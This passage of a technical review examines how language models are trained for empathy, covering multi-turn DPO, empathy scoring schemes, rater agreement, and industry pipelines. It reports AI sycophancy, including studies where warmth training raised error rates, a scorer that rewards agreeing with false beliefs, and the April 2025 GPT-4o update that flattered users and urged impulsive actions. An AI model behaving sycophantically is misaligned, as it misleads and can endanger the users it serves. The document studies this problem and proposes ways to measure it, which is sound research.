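The outcome is also a noisy label for that pair. Suppose a question about his father leads to an average final emotion score of 60, and a list of tips leads to 55. If later replies and the user's moods give the final scores a standard deviation of 15 around these averages, the conversation that starts with the better reply will end with the higher score only 59% of the time. Averaging five conversations for each reply raises this to 70%, and averaging 25 raises it to 88%.

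A developer could label the later replies the same way, by returning to each point in a conversation, trying two replies, and simulating the rest several times. In an eight-reply conversation, five simulations for each option would take 280 additional exchanges. Reinforcement learning has the same noise because it credits every reply with the final score, but it doesn't need matching prompts, so it can train on every reply in each conversation.

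Multi-turn versions of DPO compare whole conversations instead. Write $\tau_w$ for the conversation with the better outcome, $\tau_l$ for the other, and $\rho(\tau)$ for the sum of the log ratios of all the model's replies in a conversation. The loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\rho(\tau_w) - \rho(\tau_l))}\Big)$$

The user's messages cancel out of the log ratios because their probability, given the conversation so far, doesn't depend on the policy. This leaves the ordinary DPO loss, with sums of log ratios in place of single ones.

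However, the derivation from the first section no longer works exactly. Let $V(h)$ be the value of having reached the point $h$ in a conversation, allowing for the KL penalty, if the best policy continues from there. For the best policy, the sum of the log ratios satisfies

$$\beta\rho(\tau) = R(\tau) - V(h_0) - \sum_t \big(V(h_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(h_t)]\big)$$

where $h_0$ is the opening message, $h_t$ is the conversation after the user's answer to reply $t$, and the expectation is over what the user might have answered. $V(h_0)$ cancels when two conversations share an opening, just as the partition function does. The last sum doesn't cancel. It measures luck, meaning how far the user's actual answers improved the conversation's prospects compared with an average answer.

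For example, the grieving man might happen to mention that he and his father weren't speaking. The model can then say something helpful, and the conversation ends well. Multi-turn DPO credits all the model's replies, including any that didn't affect his decision to mention it. The luck term would be zero if users always gave the same answer to the same conversation. It is also small when the model exchanges messages with a computer program. Wei Xiong and colleagues used a multi-turn DPO loss in that setting in 2024, for mathematics problems in which the model could run code.

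Comparing whole conversations also penalizes good replies, since a good second reply loses probability if a bad fifth reply ruins the outcome. Aobo Kong and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a segment-level version of DPO for social conversations. They look for the turn where a conversation went wrong, sample better continuations from that point, and compare only the key segments. This makes the labels more precise but requires more simulation and a judge that can find the mistake.

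Another option is to score each reply by its long-term outcome. In CollabLLM (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues rated each reply by simulating how the conversation would continue after it. They could then train with either PPO or DPO. Their tasks were writing, coding and mathematics, but the method would also apply to RLVER's emotion scores. PERM needs less computation because its judge estimates how the person would feel from a single exchange.

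### What each study had to add

All of these projects used information about empathy beyond general preference pairs. The closest to an exception is a baseline in the PERM experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model that learned from broad preference data. This raised the overall EQ-Bench3 score by 2.2 points, compared with 6.5 for PERM. In the user study on EmpatheticDialogues, people thought the baseline's replies were as empathetic as PERM's. General preferences therefore seem to contain some information about empathy, but because this baseline used GRPO, it doesn't show how much of that information a model would learn through DPO.

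Yuan and colleagues tried a reward model from the same family in place of their rubric. The larger Qwen model then scored 3.10 for empathy, above the untrained model's 2.59 but well below the 3.74 from fine-tuning on empathetic conversations. Both results show that training on general preferences can make a model somewhat more empathetic.

| Study | Training method | What the researchers added | Source of the addition |
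|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Partner | Reinforcement learning | Empathy classifiers | Human annotations |
| Sotolar and colleagues, EmPO | Preference optimisation | Pairs based on emotion labels | An existing crowd-written dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues, PsychoCounsel-Preference | Preference optimisation | Pairs of counselling replies | Principles for judging therapists' responses |
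| Yao and colleagues, Empathy-R1 | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 200 reviewed chains of reasoning, and a reward model trained on good and bad replies | Counselling websites, a language model and a psychology professional |
| Wang and colleagues, RLVER | PPO or GRPO | 500 scenarios, and an emotion score for every reply | A language model playing the user |
| Yuan and colleagues, Kardia-R1 | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | About 19,500 conversations, and rubric scores | GPT-4o, forum profiles and a language-model judge |
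| Wang and colleagues, PERM | GRPO | 3,000 expanded prompts, and scores on four rubrics | An existing dataset, GPT-4o and a language-model judge |

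## Studies of empathy scores and the side effects of raising them

A policy trained on judgements about empathy also learns the mistakes in them, whether the training method is DPO or reinforcement learning.

### How EPITOME scores a reply

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, a widely used scoring scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues developed with clinical psychologists. It rates three ways of expressing empathy in writing, each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The paper's examples are all replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

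| Mechanism | What it covers | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Understanding what the person feels | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asking about what the person hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

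Suppose the bereaved man from the first section gets this reply: "I feel so sad for you. Sitting through meetings a week after losing your dad must be exhausting." The reply scores 2 for Emotional Reactions because it names the writer's own emotion, 2 for Interpretations because it includes a specific inference about how the man feels, and 0 for Explorations because it contains no question.

To train on these ratings, a developer has to combine them into one score or label. We can compare this reply (A) with two others. Reply B is "Everything will be all right. I understand how you feel. What happened?" Reply C is "Are you feeling alone at work?"

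| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretations | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Explorations | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| Sum, with Explorations counted three times | 4 | 5 | **6** |
| Number of strong ratings | **2** | 0 | 1 |
| Harmonic mean, as in PERM | 0 | **1** | 0 |

Each reply wins under at least one formula. Simply adding the scores counts a point for concern the same as a point for curiosity, and a change from absent to weak the same as a change from weak to strong. Preference pairs still require a choice of weighting, since A beats C under one formula and loses to it under another. Asking annotators which reply is more empathetic leaves that choice to each annotator.

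The grades are also unevenly distributed. Sharma and colleagues' annotators rated 10,143 replies. For Interpretations, they graded 2,672 as strong and only 293 as weak, so that scale is close to a yes-or-no label. For Emotional Reactions, they graded 609 as strong and 3,844 as weak.

A response that only gives advice scores 0 on all three scales, so the five productivity tips would score 0 even for a grieving user who had asked for them. A classifier may also miss the context. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), a study of empathy models, cites an earlier finding that models tend to ignore what the person seeking support wrote.

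### How well raters agree

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, crowd workers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another responds. The raters used EPITOME and three other schemes, with 21 questions in total. All three experts were co-authors of the paper. The main results use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw three examples with expert scores before rating.

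The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table gives the overall medians and the results for selected questions.

| Question | Between pairs of experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME: Emotional Reactions | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
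| EPITOME: Interpretations | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| EPITOME: Explorations | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as whether a reply asks questions, and less about whether it shows understanding. Northwestern University's announcement of the study, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), describes the models as almost as good as experts. This is fair for the medians, but Gemini was weakest at judging whether a reply dismisses someone's emotions, and a developer who mainly wants to prevent cold replies would be relying on that judgment.

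Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations in one dataset where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. Training raters doesn't necessarily fix this. Sharma and colleagues trained their annotators for up to an hour, and the annotators' average agreement with one another was 0.69. But on Kumar and colleagues' sample, the annotators' Interpretations ratings had a kappa of only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

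In newer studies, language models agree fairly well with people. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, reports kappas between two experts of 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, and kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 between each of two language-model judges and the experts' average. According to the paper, these figures can't show that a judge is better than an expert, because an average of two experts is a steadier reference than either one alone. The same caution applies to Gemini's 0.60 agreement with the median of three experts.

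Two other studies used the intraclass correlation, a similar measure. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 reached 0.746 against the human consensus, in the upper range for individual human raters. The researchers chose it from several models partly because it agreed with people, so the figure may be slightly too high. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reported 0.749 for Interpretation and 0.601 for Emotional Reactions, although its human raters were trained students, not clinicians. Kumar and colleagues' experts had particular trouble with Interpretations, so which part of empathy is hardest to rate seems to depend on the instructions and the conversations.

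### Empathy as observers rate it and as recipients feel it

All of these raters were observers. Sharma and colleagues note that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives. They rated expressed empathy because asking distressed people for ratings is difficult and ethically risky, and because psychotherapy research links expressed empathy to good outcomes.

One dataset in Kumar and colleagues' study includes ratings from recipients as well as from crowd workers and experts. Participants described a difficult personal situation, received a written response, and rated how it made them feel. On six questions, the crowd workers' ratings agreed more closely with the recipients' (median kappa 0.33) than did those of experts in empathic communication (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both rate generously out of politeness,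 in which case some of their agreement has nothing to do with empathy.

A developer therefore has to decide whose judgement to train on. Experts rate whether a reply follows good practice, while recipients rate whether it felt good. Recipients can be wrong about what helps them. *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in Scientific American, reports an experiment in which people preferred sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear, even when these gave them bad advice.

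Non-experts may still be useful for comparing replies. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* that people often fail to express the empathy they feel but reliably recognise which responses express more. This fits the earlier idea that judging is easier than writing. It may also mean that non-experts are better at choosing between replies than at grading them, which would favour preference pairs over numerical ratings.

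### What disagreement does to labels and scores

Agreement that sounds respectable can still produce many conflicting pair labels. If ratings follow a normal distribution and two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.6, they will put two random replies in the same order about 70% of the time. At a correlation of 0.33 this falls to 61%, and at 0.11 to 54%. (Kappa isn't exactly a correlation, but it is close when raters use the scale in similar ways.)

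Random labeling mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it, so a policy can still learn the right order with enough data. For example, if people prefer one reply 95% of the time but one label in five is flipped by accident, the preference rate in the dataset falls to 77%, and the reward gap that DPO fits shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2.

Noise in graded scores also makes improvements look larger than they are. If a developer generates 25 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will typically be about 2 standard deviations above average. But if the scores have a correlation of 0.6 with actual quality, the reply's quality will be only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.33, it will be only about 0.65 above.

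A rater's generosity cancels out when the developer compares two replies rated by the same person, but not when a crowd worker rated one and an expert the other. To use KTO, a developer converts ratings into desirable and undesirable labels, which depend on the cutoff. When Kumar and colleagues split the seven-point scale at different points, one expert's agreement with the crowd about how accepted a reply would make someone feel ranged from 45 to 94.7 on a 100-point measure.

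Many replies also get the same score. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, a language-model judge gave GPT's dialogues between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on every measure, while human raters didn't give them perfect scores. A graded method can learn almost nothing from scores this close together, and labels that compare pairs of replies need to allow ties. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), a study of healthcare messages, found that allowing ties made a language model's judgements more consistent with human ratings.

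A judge may also be good enough for comparing models but too noisy for labelling individual replies. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of chatbot personality, found an intraclass correlation of only 0.12 between people and language-model judges on how deferential single responses were. Averaging the scores for each model substantially improved agreement across the study's five traits. Benchmarks report such averages, but DPO and policy gradients learn from individual replies, so a judge can be less suitable for training than its benchmark results suggest.

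### What happens when models become warmer

More data can't correct a scorer that consistently favours the wrong thing. Warmth is a worrying case because people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether language models show the same conflict between comforting people and correcting them.

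The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer style while keeping its content and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B, and GPT-4o. The fine-tuned models scored as warmer on an automatic measure that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new responses warmer.

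The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They added a sentence about the user's feelings, a mistaken belief, or both to some versions of the questions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'. The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

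| Question | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| No added statement | 7.4 |
| User expresses an emotion | 8.9 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these are large increases. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was lower. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a warm model asked about the Moon landings said that opinions differ, while the original model said the landings were real.

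The increase in errors does not appear to come from a general loss of ability. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models and the originals also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect.

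As the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. In the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the figure was about 90%, but for only two models. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may have differed in more than warmth.

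*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply, raises a related objection. Based on controls trained on the same data, it attributes much of the damage to the conversations themselves, which came from the public ShareGPT collection and differ from what the models had previously learned to write. The cold models don't refute this, since rewriting answers to be short and direct could have offset some of the harm. Measuring what warmth adds requires comparing the warm models with models trained on the same conversations without a change of tone.

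The reply also found that reinforcement learning for empathy improved empathy but weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs. Adapting the tone to the task worked better against sycophancy, while explicit warmth training gave more consistent gains in empathy. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and varies with the model and training method, but both papers find that a model can become warmer and less truthful at the same time.

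Warmth is also only part of empathy, close to what EPITOME calls Emotional Reactions. A model might get better at understanding people or asking them questions without the same side effects, but Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this.

### How a warmth score can reward agreement

The fine-tuning in that study used no scorer, so the extra errors came from imitating warm text. A scorer can produce the same side effect more directly. Suppose the grieving man says he has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because he blames them for his father's death. One reply tells him he is right to trust his instincts. The other is just as gentle, but explains that the tablets protect him and urges him to speak to his doctor.

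Neither EPITOME nor the scheme for perceived empathy measures whether a reply is true. The scheme for perceived empathy rates how validated and affirmed the person would feel, so a reply can easily score higher by agreeing. Suppose a scorer gives 0.8 to a reply that agrees with the person and 0.7 to one that corrects them, and the reference policy writes these replies 20% and 80% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy for this score multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by $e^{0.1/0.05} = 7.4$, so it agrees 65% of the time.

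Policy gradients and DPO both train the model towards agreeing with the user, because the scorer gives the agreeing reply the higher score, which makes it the chosen reply in DPO. With hard labels, DPO may go further in that direction. Replacing DPO with reinforcement learning, or binary labels with precise scores from the same scorer, wouldn't help. People's own ratings could have the same bias if they prefer to hear that they are right.

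Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists. Both are possible with DPO. A developer could pair two equally warm replies and label the accurate one as chosen, or use a method like MOPO to set a minimum for accuracy. PERM's penalty for flattery has a similar purpose. These remedies require someone to check the facts, because the empathy ratings don't record accuracy.

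### Telling better empathy from a better score

RLVER's results on EQ-Bench3 showed that raising a model's score from the scorer used in training may do little for its scores on other tests. Better evidence would come from people who describe their own problems and compare replies from the original and trained models without knowing which is which. Researchers would need about 190 comparisons to reliably detect a 60% preference, and nearly 800 to detect 55%. A week later, when the pleasure of hearing agreement may have faded, they could also ask the same people whether the reply had helped.

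An easy way to test the scorer is to swap the users' messages. If a reply to the bereaved man gets the same score when it is paired with a message about a lost promotion, the score reflects sympathetic wording rather than how well the reply fits the person. Researchers could also test the scorer on pairs of equally warm replies in which only one agrees with a false belief. If it consistently scores the agreeing reply higher, training on its scores would teach sycophancy.

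Researchers could ask the empathy-trained model each factual question with and without a sad statement and a false belief, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. They would also need a control model trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone. If recipients preferred the empathy-trained model's replies to the control's, and it made no more errors even when users were sad and mistaken, that would be good evidence of better empathy. If only the training scorer's ratings rose, or recipients' preference disappeared whenever a reply had to contradict the user, the model would probably have learned to get high scores rather than to be more empathetic.

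## Evidence from deployed training pipelines

Some developers train a model with DPO and then with reinforcement learning. When they publish results for each stage, we can see how much each stage improves qualities that no program can check.

### Ai2's open models

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases the data and code behind its models. Its 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. Ai2 used the same order for the later models described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

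Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ai2 built 200,000 preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter Think model. It gave each prompt to a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and a very weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the strong model's response as chosen without comparing the two.

Ai2 used DPO because further supervised fine-tuning on the strong model's responses made the model worse, lowering its average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on pairs that contrasted these responses with the weak model's instead raised the score to 72.9. In a separate comparison of single runs, DPO followed by reinforcement learning scored 74.1, DPO alone 72.7, and reinforcement learning alone 71.9. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the project, wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that neither supervised fine-tuning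 nor reinforcement learning is enough by itself for models of this size.

The reinforcement-learning stage also used graded scores. For open-ended chat, a language-model judge scored each new response between 0 and 1. For Instruct, about 50,000 of the 172,000 training prompts were general chat, and most of the rest were mathematics, coding and precise instructions. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 scores after each stage.

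| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct, 32 billion | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO produced most of the AlpacaEval gain for Think and all of it for the two Instruct models, whose scores fell during reinforcement learning. The comparison between the methods isn't fair, because DPO came first and reinforcement learning had several other goals. AlpacaEval also measures which answer a judge prefers overall, so it provides little evidence about empathy. But the results make it hard to argue that DPO is unsuitable for qualities without a checkable answer.

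DPO can also change a quality that nobody labelled. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines the 260,000 DPO pairs for the Instruct model. Ai2 made 125,000 of them by contrasting a strong model with a weak one, and another 125,000 by having GPT-4.1 judge responses from 23 models. The other 10,000 covered multi-turn conversations. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled, and reinforcement learning didn't bring it back down. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone, so how developers build pairs can affect a model's tone even when the pairs have nothing to do with tone.

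Ai2's experience also shows why a developer might want to do as much as possible with DPO. The first reinforcement-learning run for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days. Better software cut this to six days, but Ai2 still used about 14 times as much compute to generate responses as to train on them. Reasoning models write very long responses, so the ratio would be lower for a support assistant with short replies.

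### NVIDIA's use of score gaps

NVIDIA modified DPO to use graded scores in 2024, the same year Badrinath and colleagues first published their claim. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes training the model with DPO and then with three rounds of a new method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO). Most of the preference pairs were synthetic, and NVIDIA's own reward model had ranked them. NVIDIA said it used RPO because fitting the size of the score gap, which DPO ignores, prevents overfitting.

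In RPO, the implicit reward has to match the reward model's scores. If $r^*$ is the reward model and $\eta$ sets the scale of its scores, the loss for two responses is

$$\mathbb{D}\Big[\beta\rho(y_1) - \beta\rho(y_2),\;\; \eta\big(r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance and $\rho$ is the log ratio to the reference policy. With a squared distance, this is the same kind of regression as REBEL and Cardinal DPO. Another option is to turn both gaps into choice probabilities with the logistic function and use the KL divergence between them. Up to a constant, this gives the DPO loss with a soft label.

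*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) presents RPO as a framework that includes DPO and several other algorithms as special cases. Nemotron-4 is relevant to graded objectives because NVIDIA trained this very large model on the size of the score differences between responses, using a close relative of DPO. The scores came from a separate reward model, so NVIDIA needed more information than the order of the responses. NVIDIA has since moved towards reinforcement learning, and trained Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) with supervised fine-tuning, verifiable rewards and RLHF.

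### Developers that rely on reinforcement learning

Other developers use reinforcement learning for style and helpfulness. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. For tasks such as mathematics, the reward comes from programs that check the answers. For open-ended requests, it comes from the model comparing pairs of its own responses against written rubrics. Moonshot also keeps training the model as a judge on tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgement improves along with the policy. Like DPO, this method starts from comparisons, but the responses compared are ones the model generates during training.

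The training recipe in Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) ends with a general reinforcement-learning stage, in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores responses to open-ended requests that have no reference answer. DeepSeek's V3.2 report (2025) describes a language-model judge that uses a separate rubric for each prompt.

We know less about the most widely used models. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) says that leading laboratories don't disclose in full how they shape their assistants' character. Anthropic has said that it uses a form of Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the feedback a model learns from. OpenAI trains its models to follow a published document called the Model Spec. Neither company has released enough to show how much of a model's warmth comes from DPO, reinforcement learning or imitation.

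### Persona traits from written principles

Maiya and colleagues built an open version of this kind of training and used DPO for its central step. They trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and deliberately harmful ones. The "loving" persona is the closest to empathy. They describe it as a gentle assistant that validates feelings and offers kind, hopeful support.

The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona. They told a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, to behave according to these statements and used its answers as the chosen responses. The rejected responses came from the model in training, which answered the same prompts without the statements. Each pair therefore contrasts an answer that should show the trait with one that may not, and no person or judge has to label it.

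They then ran DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, plus a penalty for drifting and a small supervised loss on the chosen responses. That loss helps stop the chosen responses from losing probability, a known problem with plain DPO. In a final stage, each model wrote 12,000 texts in its new character, such as reflections on its values and conversations with itself, and was trained on them with supervised fine-tuning.

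One test measured how well the trained model showed its character in a conversation that had started without it. The original model wrote the first answer, and the trained model wrote the second after the user asked for more. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written the second answer. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

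| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone usually made the persona recognisable, and the extra supervised stage made it more stable. In another test, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a judge guessed which one the model had picked. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona, so three quite different models ended up with similar characters.

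This experiment is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim about empathy if ten sentences and a teacher model don't count as additional data. If they do count, it shows how little is needed to produce the data. It doesn't show that developers can control the degree of care, though, because the pairs contrast a caring teacher with an ordinary model, and none of the tests checks whether a developer could ask for slightly more care and get only that.

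The evidence has other weaknesses. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the chosen responses and judged the traits, so the scores could favour the way it interprets "loving", a possible circularity the researchers acknowledge. They also used no human raters, tested no version with reinforcement learning, and trained no model with 10 billion parameters or more.

They also seem too generous in concluding that only the harmful persona noticeably reduced general ability. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona, a drop of several standard errors. Warmth may not be the cause, because Qwen's score also fell, to 47.9%, with a persona that tells users hard truths. With the loving persona, Llama's score barely changed and Gemma's rose by 2.7 points. The researchers didn't test answers to sad or mistaken users, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest accuracy losses from warmth.

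### OpenAI's advice to customers

OpenAI's advice to outside developers who fine-tune some of its models nearly reverses the claim about empathy. *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness. It recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores new responses during training, for complex tasks with measurable feedback.

In an example from the guide, a fictional company wants an enthusiastic support assistant. OpenAI's code generated 500 customer questions and two replies to each. The preferred reply came from instructions to be "outrageously friendly", and the other from instructions to be terse, with "no empathy or politeness". The code used 400 pairs for training and set aside 50 for testing. A judge scored replies from 0 to 4, and DPO raised the average from 2.525 to about 2.98.

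A binary method therefore raised a graded score with only 400 synthetic pairs. But the test was small, its questions came from the same generator as the training data, and the rubric mostly measured how energetic the replies were. A reply with emojis and exclamation marks could get the top score as long as it showed clear empathy and offered help. That tone may suit questions about delivery times, but it would be awful for someone closing a dead parent's account.

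OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says that qualified experts working independently should agree on the answer to a training task. The model must also have some success at the task before training, and its scores must leave room for improvement. It's doubtful that empathy meets the first condition, since even experts in empathic communication agreed only moderately on whether a reply showed understanding. Switching to DPO wouldn't resolve that disagreement. However, the same page names style as a possible objective, so OpenAI's advice isn't entirely consistent.

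The advice is still online, but few developers can act on it. OpenAI's comparison of the methods, *Model optimization*, says these guides are moving to its legacy documentation. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. The only model available for reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, is due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's DPO guide lists a shutdown date of 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI also plans to close the evaluation service used in the example on 30 November 2026.

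In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini on its own cloud platform. Developers who don't want their choice of methods to depend on a provider's schedule can use open models, where OpenAI's reasons for matching a method to a task also apply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of tone came from reinforcement learning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

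OpenAI trains such updates by supervised fine-tuning on good responses, followed by reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec, and whether users like the responses. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

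OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while user feedback scores the agreeable reply 0.4 higher. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. If that weight rises to 50% and the scores stay the same, the agreeable reply leads by 0.05, and reinforcement learning starts to favour it.

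The new model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval in the trial was also a poor check on the new reward, because it was close to what the reward measured.

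By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised changes to training and more ways for users to give feedback, and noted that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. In the later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let problems with personality or honesty block a release, and give more weight to expert testers.

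OpenAI had new responses, several scorers, and feedback from a huge number of users, which is everything reinforcement learning is supposed to add to DPO. The extra feedback probably made the result worse. Olmo 3's rise in sycophancy came from a DPO stage, so neither method protects a developer who isn't measuring sycophancy.

### A worked case: a support assistant

Suppose a company has 50,000 preference pairs for its support assistant, each with a different customer message. Annotators marked which reply they preferred overall but did not label empathy. The company wants more empathetic replies without losing accuracy. Numbers below without a named source are illustrative.

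The company should first check whether its existing labels favour more empathetic replies. Two people could each read 500 random pairs and judge which reply is more empathetic, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the preferred reply is also the more empathetic one in 70% of pairs, ordinary DPO on the existing data is worth trying first. If the figure is only 52%, the labels provide almost no training signal for empathy, and adding more of the same kind won't help.

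If many pairs contain one warm reply and one cold one, the company can keep the replies and relabel the pairs. A language-model judge compares the replies in each pair twice, once in each order, which takes 100,000 calls. Pairs with inconsistent verdicts are probably close to ties, so the company drops them. Maiya and colleagues filtered their judge's comparisons of coherence in the same way. If a fifth of the pairs are dropped, 40,000 remain. The company can use the 1,000 human judgements to test how accurate the judge is.

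Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the number of judge requests grows with the number of criteria in a rubric. Scoring all 100,000 replies on seven criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, would take 700,000 calls. They also note that adding up the points can give the same reward to replies that meet different criteria.

The new labels would disagree with the old ones on about 19,200 of the 40,000 pairs. Training only on the new labels would discard the annotators' judgments of overall quality, so the company should keep both sets. It could use MOPO to set a minimum for empathy, or MODPO to combine the old labels with empathy scores.

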